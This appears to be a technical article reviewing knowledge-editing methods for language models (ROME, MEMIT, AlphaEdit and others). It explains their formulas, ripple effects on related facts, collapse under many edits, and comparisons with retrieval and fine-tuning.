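Scores have since risen a great deal, especially for models that reason in steps. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) reports a score of 90.2% on *MQuAKE*'s invented changes for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. That model had learned to reason over new facts that the researchers supplied with the question, so the result did not come from a narrow edit to its weights.

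Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited the weights and then asked the models multi-step questions as an ordinary chatbot user would. A second model graded how well each reply agreed with the new fact, from 0 to 100. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 65.8 after ROME edits, up from 6.4 before. Of the edited model's replies, 56.7% got full marks and 24.2% got none. In 81.3% of the correct replies, the model worked through the steps in order. If an edit makes a model recall Lyon as the capital of France, the model can then recall Lyon's rivers, so the edit has to change only one step.

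The older tests required the final answer immediately, so they partly measured whether a model could skip those steps. Despite the newer result, the edits still had side effects. On other questions about the same subject, the ROME-edited Qwen model preferred the planted answer to the correct one in about 67% of cases.

Ye and colleagues also describe a mathematical counterpart to the swan problem. An edit's loss covers only the edited statement, so two models that reproduce that statement equally well have the same loss, even if they answer everything else differently. Details of the method, such as which layers it changes, determine which model the edit produces. Even a routine setting can matter. For MEMIT, an extension of ROME, cutting one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 reduced unwanted spread more than a separate method that other researchers had designed to reduce it.

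### Predicting where an edit spreads

Logic says little about where an edit will actually spread, but the model's weights offer some clues. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compare the gradients of two facts. The gradient of a fact lists how much a small change to each weight would raise the probability of its answer. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

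GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(x), ∇P(y)),

where P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of the original answers. If training takes a small step that raises P(x), the change in P(y) is roughly proportional to this cosine. Near 1, the two facts move together, and near 0, changing one leaves the other alone. Editing methods such as ROME don't take plain gradient steps, so whether the measure works for them is an empirical matter.

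Qin and colleagues tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 with questions from RippleEdits. The correlation between GradSim and how well an edit spread to related facts reached 0.85. The points formed two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the gap between the clusters. They found no significant correlation on questions whose answers should stay the same, so GradSim gives some indication of whether an edit will spread to the facts it should change, but little indication of whether it will damage others.

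Two statements can have high GradSim even when an edit to one shouldn't change the answer to the other. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The abstract links such failures to very low GradSim, but GradSim was very high for negation. The statement and its denial depend on much the same weights, so the edit made the same answer more likely for both. An edit should also carry over when the same fact is stated in another language, but in Baichuan, a bilingual model, edits carried over poorly between English and Chinese. GradSim between the English and Chinese versions of a fact was mostly near zero.

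In another of their examples, the edited models answered "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. That is certainly wrong, but Qin and colleagues give Arabic as the correct answer, which is questionable because people don't forget English when they change citizenship. A model that still answered "English" would fail this test even though it had changed its beliefs less.

Wanted and unwanted spread are hard to separate because one change to the weights causes both. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.53% of the related facts that should have changed did so correctly, but the edits corrupted 64.74% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Facts that should stay the same were more likely to be corrupted when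 the model represented them much like the edited fact, or when many of them lay close together. Facts that should change tended to update correctly more often when they were moderately close, but very close facts with different new answers could interfere with each other.

The trade-off isn't strict, because GLAME, the method whose edits carried over most to related facts that should change, also corrupted the fewest facts. Huang and colleagues' method works out what should happen to all the neighbouring facts before changing the weights, and skips an edit if the plan seems unlikely to work. On Llama 3 8B it scored 72.1 for logical generalisation and 72.4 for relation specificity, compared with 63.1 and 58.7 for the best rival methods. Removing the part that protects neighbouring facts lowered relation specificity to 56.1 but logical generalisation only to 70.8, so the two can be controlled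 partly separately.

All the methods in that comparison received lists of related facts to change and facts to keep, so the scores don't show that an editor can work out the consequences alone. The researchers generated the lists with logical rules. They then checked the lists for a sample of 200 edits from RippleEdits and judged 92.5% valid and free of conflicts.

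## How is a single fact rewritten in a model's weights?

Methods such as ROME and MEMIT, usually called locate-then-edit methods, change a fact without training the model's weights on it. Researchers first look for the layers that the model uses to recall the fact, then calculate a change to one matrix in one or more of those layers. The calculation is simple enough to follow by hand, and it largely explains why an edit spreads to some questions and not to others.

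### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) together with causal tracing, a test of which parts of a model's internal activity matter for recalling a fact. The test runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt with "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal activity.
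2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likelier again, that vector carried information the model needed.

They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already knew. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLP layers. Restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

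Those last two figures come from restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one MLP layer's output had almost no effect. The decisive token also varied. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, it was "Windows" rather than the last words of the name.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers look up a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also guessed that any of those layers could hold a given fact equally well.

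### A layer as a memory

An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear step, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector called the key, k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the incoming vector. On this view, the key computed at the last token of "France" identifies the subject, and the value carries some of the model's stored information about France.

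A single matrix can store many such pairs, an idea researchers studied in the 1970s. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys and the columns of a matrix V are the corresponding values, the editing methods assume that training has made WK as close to V as possible. If all the keys were at right angles to each other, an editor could change one value without changing the others. But a language model deals with far more subjects than the layer has dimensions, so some of their keys must overlap, as features do.

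### The ROME update

To make Lyon the capital of France, ROME needs a key for the subject and a value for the new fact.

To compute the key, k*, the program runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "France" and averages the keys at the last token.

The program finds the value, v*, by searching for a vector that would make the model complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" if the layer produced that vector at the end of "France". The search changes only this vector, not the weights. It also includes a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's output probabilities on chosen inputs move away from the original model's. Here the input is "France is a", chosen so that the model continues to treat France as a country.

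ROME then replaces W with

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

- W and W' are the layer's second matrix before and after the edit.
- Wk* is the value that the layer currently produces for France, so v* − Wk* is the correction it needs.
- C = KKᵀ describes how the keys of ordinary text are spread over the possible directions. Nobody can list the keys a model has stored, so the researchers estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
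- The sign ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, or flips a matrix in the same way.
- Λ is the correction, divided by a number that makes it come out at the right size for k*.

Multiplying W' by k* gives v*, because the two copies of (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* cancel, leaving Wk* + v* − Wk* = v*. Many other matrices also map k* to v*, but of these, W' has the smallest total squared error on the pairs already in the memory, provided that the assumptions about W and C hold. The edit therefore stores the new fact exactly, but it can still change old ones.

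The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. In GPT-2 XL, W has about 10 million entries. The edit can change all of them, though 8,000 numbers are enough to describe it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this unusual structure to identify the edited layer.

For any other key k, the change in the layer's output is

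W'k − Wk = s(v* − Wk*), where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*.

So every key receives the same correction, multiplied by its own share s. A key is unaffected only if its share is zero.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that keys and values have two numbers each, and that W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix turns any key (a, b) into (0, a + b).

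| Key | Share s | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.44) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.44) | (0, 1.34) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
| (0.04, 1) | 0.04 | (0.04, 1) | (0, 1.04) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If (0.6, 0.8) is the key for an unrelated subject, that subject still receives 60% of a correction meant for France, because the leakage is proportional to the overlap between the two keys. But an edit also needs overlap to carry over to other wordings. If (0.9, 0.44) is the key for France in a rephrased question, it should receive most of the correction. Only their keys distinguish a paraphrase from an unrelated fact in the formula.

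In real models, the keys of different subjects seem to overlap very little. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between keys in Qwen2.5-7B in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The cosine was between 0.88 and 0.92 for keys from different wordings about one subject, and about 0.04 for keys from two different subjects.

An edit affects other facts about the same subject more than it affects facts about other subjects. The texts that produce k* end in "France" and don't mention capitals, so a question about France's currency yields much the same key and retrieves the value that the search tuned to produce "Lyon". MEMIT computes its keys in the same way, and Ye and colleagues measured the effects of its edits in three models. On questions about another property of the edited subject, the models preferred the planted answer in 70–75%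 of cases, up from 2–6% before the edits. On questions about the same property of another subject, the figure rose only from 10–16% to 18–21%.

The choice of key also explains why reversed questions fail. "Which country has Lyon as its capital?" contains the key for Lyon, which the edit didn't target. Meng and colleagues note that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

Within these limits, ROME worked well on single facts. In tests on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, inserted one at a time, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 96.4% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, where the old answer was still right, the model favored it in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer cut this to 40.4%. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he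 had worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit had affected more than the edited sentence, but the model had made up the details.

### Many edits at once

ROME writes one fact at a time, and each new edit can leak onto the keys of earlier ones. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates one change for a whole batch. With the new keys side by side in K₁ and their values in V₁, the change to a layer is

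Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁.

R contains the corrections for all the new facts. C₀ has the same role as C, and is multiplied by a number λ that sets how much the old pairs count against the new ones. Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not require an exact match to the new values. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would halve both the edit and the leakage: (1, 0) would become (0.5, 0.5), and (0.6, 0.8) would become (0.3, 1.1).

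MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, it uses layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 takes a sixth of the correction, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 takes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step because a change in one layer affects the input to the next.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J. The edited model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions and to 89.7% of their paraphrases, while accuracy on unrelated facts stayed close to its original 27%. When they made the same 10,000 edits one at a time with ROME, 21.0% succeeded and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

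### What AlphaEdit guarantees

MEMIT weighs old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove this trade-off by letting the change act only in directions that the old keys don't use. They represent what the model should keep by the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, side by side in a matrix K₀. They then multiply the change by a projection matrix P, which removes every part of it that would act on those keys. This gives ΔPK₀ = 0, and so

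(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The edited layer therefore produces the same value as before for every key in the sample.

We can try this in two dimensions by protecting the key (0.6, 0.8). If we ignore a small penalty on the size of the change, the projected edit still turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. But (0, 1), which ROME left unchanged, moves to (0.75, 0.25), so protecting one key has shifted the side effect to another. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so the shifted side effect may not affect anything important, but the guarantee doesn't cover keys outside the sample.

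The guarantee is also only approximate for the sampled keys, because so many keys rarely leave any direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how far the keys extend in that direction, is below 10⁻². An exact guarantee would make an edit impossible if the sample contained the key k* itself, because no matrix could both keep that key's value and change it. The projection also doesn't account for what should change. If the sample includes a key for Paris, the method protects whatever that key retrieves, including that Paris is the capital of France.

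After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the score for similar subjects that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT, so a lot can still change outside the sample.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these editing scores and then tested larger numbers of edits. After 5,000 edits, the planted answer beat the original in only 48–49% of cases in all four models they tested. After 10,000, the figure ranged from 47.5% in Llama 3.2 3B to 97.8% in GPT-J, and they could not tell whether GPT-J had really recovered. One possible cause of the drop is that the edits run out of free directions, since the method computes P only once and each batch of edits must also avoid disturbing the earlier ones.

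Whether an edit succeeds also depends on the model's architecture. In Gemma 2 2B, only 45% of 2,000 edits succeeded. The formula assumes that the model adds an MLP layer's output to the running vector unchanged, but Gemma 2 rescales the output first. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this is why so many edits failed.

### Rephrased questions about one subject

Edits to the capital and the currency of France have the same key, and a matrix can give a key only one value. MEMIT-Merge, an extension of MEMIT, searches for a single value that produces both new answers. Liu and colleagues found that models edited in this way could complete statements like those used for the edit, but often failed when a user asked for the same fact in a question or an instruction.

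They explain the failure by comparing two lengths. The tolerance is the amount of random noise that can be added to v* before the model starts to lose the new answer. It averaged 92.9 for single edits, but only 23.3 for joint edits, where one value had to serve several facts. The deviation is how far a new wording shifts the edit's effect on the layer's output. It averaged 26.1, slightly more than the tolerance for joint edits.

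The deviation is surprisingly large, given that different wordings produce such similar keys. The researchers attribute this to C⁻¹, which magnifies differences in directions where the keys of ordinary text rarely vary. For example, let C have 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let k* = (1, 0.1). If a rephrased question has the key (1, 0), that key's cosine with k* is 0.995, but the question receives only 0.5 of the correction. If C were the identity matrix, the share would be 0.99.

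So C, which is meant to protect other facts, can stop an edit from carrying over to a new wording. Replacing C with the identity matrix cut the average deviation to 17.4. Liu and colleagues combined this change with a search for v* that uses several wordings. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate for instruction-style questions rose from 75.5% to 86.7%, while locality barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.3%. They argue that the protection was redundant because the keys of different subjects are already nearly at right angles. The locality scores support this, although some pairs of subjects could still have very similar keys even if the average overlap is low.

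Their geometric explanation is plausible but rough. They measured tolerance with random noise, whereas a new wording shifts the value in a particular direction, which could do more or less harm than noise of the same length. The explanation also explains little about single edits, where the tolerance is far larger than the deviation. Ren and colleagues use a related argument about rarely used directions to explain the wider damage that weight edits cause.

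### Does a fact have a location?

ROME edits the middle layers because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, pointed to them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing also shows which layer to edit for an individual fact. Of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, tracing placed many outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20. The researchers then edited each fact at several layers and measured how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

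Edits generally did not work better at layers with a strong tracing effect, as they should have if it helped to edit a fact where it is stored. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

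ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little of the variation when they used fine-tuning, scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, or edited GPT-2 XL. They then tried tasks in which location might matter more, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

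They hypothesize that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since each layer adds its output to the same running vector. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The hypothesis is a little odd, because reordering a transformer's layers usually does serious damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

Meng and colleagues had taken ROME's success in the middle layers as confirmation that the model stores facts there. The later result undermines that inference, because an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit, since it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

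An editor can therefore change a model's answer without finding every place that contributes to the fact. But if an edit works by overriding the old fact, that fact may survive elsewhere in the model and still be used when a question draws on it in another way. That would fit the multi-step failures in which deeper layers still supplied the old fact, and the small networks that computed something like the right sum before overwriting it.

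Hase and colleagues tested only short English statements about named subjects, in models of at most six billion parameters. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. A fact about France at least has a name that can serve as the lookup key, but it is unclear what the key would be for a concept such as addition, which applies to any pair of numbers.

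## What else changes when the weights are rewritten?

A language model usually still works after one edit, but hundreds of edits in a row can leave it unable to answer anything. That collapse is weak evidence about the effects of a single edit, so the two cases need to be tested separately.

### One edit

Ren and colleagues tested single edits on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 facts from ZsRE, a set of short questions and answers. The model wrote out its replies, and a second model judged whether they matched the reference answers. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer to 80% of the edited questions and 71% of their paraphrases. But it answered only 7% of unrelated questions correctly, down from about 14% before editing. Editing also roughly halved the share of unrelated questions that two larger models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3-14B, answered correctly.

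ROME looked much safer in the original tests by Meng and colleagues, where the score for similar subjects barely fell. Those tests check whether the model gives the old answer a higher probability than the planted one, so a model that has switched to a third answer can still pass.

With the better methods, a few edits did not destroy broader abilities. Ren and colleagues edited a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and tested it on five sets of maths problems. Its average score was 53.5% before editing, 50.7% after ten ROME edits and 53.9% after ten AlphaEdit edits. The ROME edits lowered its score more on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 28.8% to 18.7%. Ten edits with MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes, reduced every maths score to zero.

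The reasoning model sometimes rejected an edited fact as it reasoned. One edit made Dagobert, the name of several Frankish kings, the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is a son of Oedipus. When asked who Eteocles's father was, the model first named Dagobert, then wrote "Wait, no", described Eteocles as a king of the Franks, and settled on Clovis I. This partly fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a forced exception will not survive further thought, but the model didn't return to the correct answer. The edit seems to have led it to place Eteocles in Frankish history, and it kept him there after rejecting Dagobert.

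### Hundreds of edits

The table shows the share of edited questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered with the new fact as Ren and colleagues repeatedly applied each method to the same model.

| Edits so far | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | AlphaEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 79 | 83 |
| 10 | 73 | 74 | 83 |
| 20 | 43 | 73 | 83 |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 83 |
| 500 | 2 | 71 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

ROME fails between 20 and 50 edits, and MEMIT between 500 and 1,000. By then, the models also get almost every unrelated question wrong. The number of facts can't fully explain this, because Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts with MEMIT in a single batch and the model kept working. Repeatedly changing the same weights seems to do more damage than making one large, coordinated change.

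These models had lost more than the edited facts. Ren and colleagues tried adding the relevant facts to the prompt, so an edited model only had to read the answer. This produced the right answer 84% of the time after ten ROME edits, but never after 100. The reasoning model also scored zero on every set of maths problems after 100 ROME edits.

AlphaEdit is an exception to the paper's conclusion that weight editing consistently damages core abilities. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the reasoning model averaged 53.1% in maths, almost the same as before. However, AlphaEdit failed almost completely under repeated editing in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, the share of unrelated questions answered correctly eventually fell from 14% to 8%.

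Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and tracked abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 out of 1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after about 5,000 edits. The older GPT-J's scores fell less, but they also started lower on several of the tests.

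They also used XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, to check whether a model refuses the right ones. Llama 3 8B's score fell sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none of the edits concerned refusals. Its reading and exam scores were collapsing over the same stretch, so this may be part of a general breakdown rather than a specific loss of safety training, though the result would be much the same for someone running the model.

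### Why small changes might add up

Ren and colleagues trace the damage to directions that a model barely uses. A layer's activity varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Take n texts, and let σₖ be the singular value for direction k, so that σₖ/√n is the typical size of the activity in that direction. If an edit shifts the activity there by cₖ, the relative change is

Rₖ = |cₖ| / (σₖ/√n) = √n |cₖ| / σₖ.

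In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical size of the activity is about 16 in the strongest direction and about 0.0000001 in the weakest. A shift of 0.1 would be negligible in the strongest direction but nearly a million times the normal activity in the weakest. Later layers receive this distortion and may pass it on.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The activity really is this uneven, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse.
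- One edit changes the activity little enough to treat the effect as linear.
- The directions themselves stay roughly fixed over a short run of edits.

If every edit pushes in the same direction, Rₖ after T edits is T times its value after one edit. This is a worst case, since edits that push in different directions would partly cancel.

The measurements support the first assumption, but they don't show that Rₖ explains the collapse. After a single edit, Rₖ was above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in many layers, yet models with ten such edits could still do maths. In layer 5, Rₖ averaged 339 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, although the three methods later behaved very differently. Nearly all of that average came from one direction out of 4,096, where Rₖ was about 1.4 million. A change can be very large relative to the activity in a direction and still not matter if that activity was close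 to zero. Ren and colleagues also say that a large Rₖ indicates risk, not failure.

Rₖ also tended to rise as performance fell. For ROME, the rank correlation was between −0.86 and −0.91 on all four editing scores, but for AlphaEdit it was weak. Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret, because both quantities change as edits accumulate and would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

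The failure of the third assumption provides better evidence. Ren and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions in layer 30 before and after editing. A score of 1 means that the directions had not moved. Under ROME, the score was 0.97 after ten edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, which closely matches the collapse in the table. Under AlphaEdit, it was still 0.96 at the end of the dataset. So the models that failed were those whose strongest directions had moved, regardless of what happened in the weak ones.

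Ren and colleagues connect this to "representation shattering", a term from Nishi and colleagues' 2025 study of transformers on synthetic data. In that study, editing distorted the overall arrangement of a model's internal representations, and performance was worse when the distortion was greater. This could plausibly explain the collapse after many edits, but it explains less about a single ROME edit, which left the ten strongest directions almost unchanged.

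### High scores and broken text

Studies disagree about how well editing works partly because they score it differently. Many use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct beginning of an answer and checks only whether the model predicts the next token. If the new answer is "San Salvador University", the evaluator gives the model "San Salvador" before it has to produce "University", which a user would not do. When Ren and colleagues required complete answers, none of the weight-editing methods came close to the near-perfect scores that earlier papers had reported for single edits.

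Suresh and Hariharan found a larger gap after making 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B. The editing scores were as high as Fang and colleagues had reported, but the edited model wrote incoherent text. One cause was a fault in the published text-generation code. Replacing that code improved the unedited model's writing but did not fix the edited model's. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the rest of the problem came from the code or the edits.

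The edits do not always ruin a model's writing. Ren and colleagues still got correct written answers from Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. But those answers were at most 50 tokens long, which is too short to show whether the model could still write a coherent page.

### True updates in medicine

Most of these experiments insert false facts, so some of the damage could come from forcing a model to accept falsehoods. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) uses true facts. Its benchmark contains 6,196 findings from cancer trials, each stating whether one treatment is superior to, inferior to, or no different from another for a certain condition. The study compared 12 methods of adding 283 findings published from 2025 onwards, in 48 weekly batches, to five models with four to eight billion parameters.

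MEMIT raised accuracy on the updated comparisons by 21 percentage points on average, while AlphaEdit lowered it by 9. Although the edits introduced true information, both methods did substantial damage to answers about other conditions in the same group of cancers and to general abilities such as following instructions. On questions that required a reasoned comparison instead of a one-word verdict, scores fell by as much as 59 points.

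Fine-tuning did better in the same test. Methods that train small adapters or replay old examples raised accuracy on the updated comparisons by 49 points, and by 19 points when the question named the two treatments in reverse order. Performance on neighbouring facts suffered only mildly. But these methods barely improved reasoned comparisons or treatment recommendations, and accuracy on earlier batches fell by 20 to 30 points as new ones arrived.

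The side effects also depend on the type of fact. Thede and colleagues repeated part of the test with Wikidata facts that change over time, where MEMIT raised accuracy on the updated facts by 38 points and lowered it on neighbouring facts by only 2. A Wikidata fact usually has one named subject, which MEMIT can use as its key. A comparison between two treatments has no obvious single subject, and the same treatments appear in many other comparisons. These differences may explain some of the extra damage from editing treatment comparisons.

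### Leaving the weights alone

Ren and colleagues compared the editing methods with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a simple baseline that stores new facts as text, looks up those that seem relevant to a question, and puts them in the prompt. After all the ZsRE updates, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer to 84% of edited questions with SCR and 69% with AlphaEdit. On questions about a consequence of the new fact, the figures were 46% and 9%.

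SCR had the best average over the four editing scores in every ZsRE comparison, though it wasn't best on every score. With single edits to Qwen3-14B, ROME produced the new answer 68% of the time and SCR 49%. SCR also took about twice as long to answer.

Retrieval did far worse in the medical test. The best-known keyword method raised accuracy on the updated comparisons by only 11 points and barely helped with anything else. Its top three results included the right evidence only about 40% of the time. When Thede and colleagues put the right evidence into the prompt, scores rose by 20 to 50 points on all types of question. Retrieval avoids damaging the weights, but it depends on finding the right text. That is easier for a question about one named person than for a question about one of thousands of similar drug trials.

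### Errors five links away

In these tests, researchers choose in advance which other facts to check, so they can miss damage elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, looked for damage across a large graph of facts. A language model proposed the facts, and the researchers checked them against Wikidata and kept only questions with one clear answer. The graph has 100,015 entities, such as people and places, and 432,562 facts linking them. Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity.

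Each update replaced one true answer with a false one, such as Paris with Lyon. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on 650 questions: 150 taught the new fact, 400 covered true facts distant in the graph, and 100 came from other domains. With four questions per step and up to eight passes through the data, training one fact could take about 1,300 steps.

They then tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five steps, using only questions that the model had answered correctly before. The flip rate at distance d is

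FR_d = F_d / C_d,

where C_d is the number of such questions and F_d is the number the model now gets wrong. Across four models and about 139,000 tests, 36% of the answers flipped. The rate ranged from 21% for Gemma-4-31B to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B. Similar names explained very little of this: the correlation between flips and the similarity of two entities' names was only 0.05.

The errors declined only slowly with distance from the edited fact. In a separate set of updates to Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate was 93.9% at one step, 79.6% at two and 74.6% at five. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as errors spreading through connected knowledge. But the slow decline could also mean that the training disturbed the model's answers everywhere, with a smaller extra effect near the edited fact. If that general disturbance caused all the flips at five steps, and was equally strong at one step, the false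 fact would account for only about 19 of the 94 percentage points at one step.

Checking whether that is right would require training the model on the 500 neutral questions alone and counting how many answers flip, but the paper includes no such run. A second control would replace the false answer in the 150 targeted questions with the true one. Comparing these two runs with the original would separate the effect of learning a falsehood from that of training so much on short questions. Zhang and colleagues set aside 50 unrelated questions to detect general damage, but they report no scores for them. Some flips may not be lost knowledge, because the scoring requires an exact match with an accepted name and could count a change in phrasing as an error.

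Two other results in the paper point towards general disturbance. After training on 100 false facts from CounterFact at once, Qwen3.5-9B got 89.9% of the tested facts wrong, even though those facts shared no entity with the updates. The paper also tests a remedy, a KL penalty on a small set of "anchor" questions. Using widely referenced facts as anchors cut the average flip rate from 79.8% to 68.0%. These anchors came from parts of the graph with no path to the edited fact's neighbourhood. If errors spread along the links between facts, it is hard to see why protecting such remote facts would help.

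The paper's main claim is that popular facts, those whose answer is also the answer to many other facts in the graph, flip more often than rare ones after a nearby update. This held in all four models. It is surprising because earlier work found rare facts harder to learn and retain. One possible explanation is that common answers are easier to guess. A model might correctly answer "United States" without having learned the particular fact, then get it wrong after training shifts its guesses. Rare answers are much harder to guess, so the rare facts that pass the first test may be ones the model had learned well.

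The evidence that changing a popular fact also does more damage is weaker. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B and noisy in the other models. Even in that model, the anchor experiment gave the opposite result when no anchors were used. Updates to rare facts flipped 85.1% of the tested answers, while updates to popular facts flipped 80.5%. Each group contained only ten updates, so neither result is secure. Zhang and colleagues also found that updates to popular facts changed the model's attention to directly connected entities more than updates to rare facts did, but the difference was inconsistent for more distant entities.

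### Limiting the damage

Developers of editing methods have responded with better constraints on the weight changes. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) first examined why AlphaEdit keeps working after so many edits. In Llama 3 8B, the projection meant to protect old knowledge blocked only a few dozen directions and let nearly all others through. Switching it off barely changed the editing scores in most of the settings tested.

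The outcome depended on the penalty on the size of each change. The model collapsed with a very weak penalty and recovered with a stronger one. Ren and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Raising the same penalty from 1 to 10 increased AlphaEdit's success after a full sequence of edits to Llama 3.1 8B from 37% to 67%, though it reduced the success of single edits from 87% to 65%. Making the projection stricter protected similar subjects better, but far fewer edits worked because it also blocked directions needed to store the new facts.

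FisherEdit penalises a change more if it affects a weight that matters for the model's other answers. For each weight, Yang and colleagues calculate F, the average squared gradient of the model's loss over 1,000 MMLU questions. If Δᵢⱼ is the change to one weight, the penalty is proportional to

Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ².

For a small edit, the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after is approximately half the sum of F × (change in weight)² over all weights, where F is each weight's Fisher information. This approximation ignores interactions between weights. Moving a weight with F = 4 by 0.1 therefore adds as much to the sum as moving a weight with F = 0.04 by 1.

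On CounterFact, the improvement over AlphaEdit was modest. In Llama 3 8B, the score for similar subjects rose from 73.3 to 75.7 and the paraphrase score rose from 90.2 to 90.9. In Qwen2.5-7B, the paraphrase score rose from 64.2 to 71.1, while the score for similar subjects barely changed. Yang and colleagues also report better accuracy on general tasks than with earlier methods.

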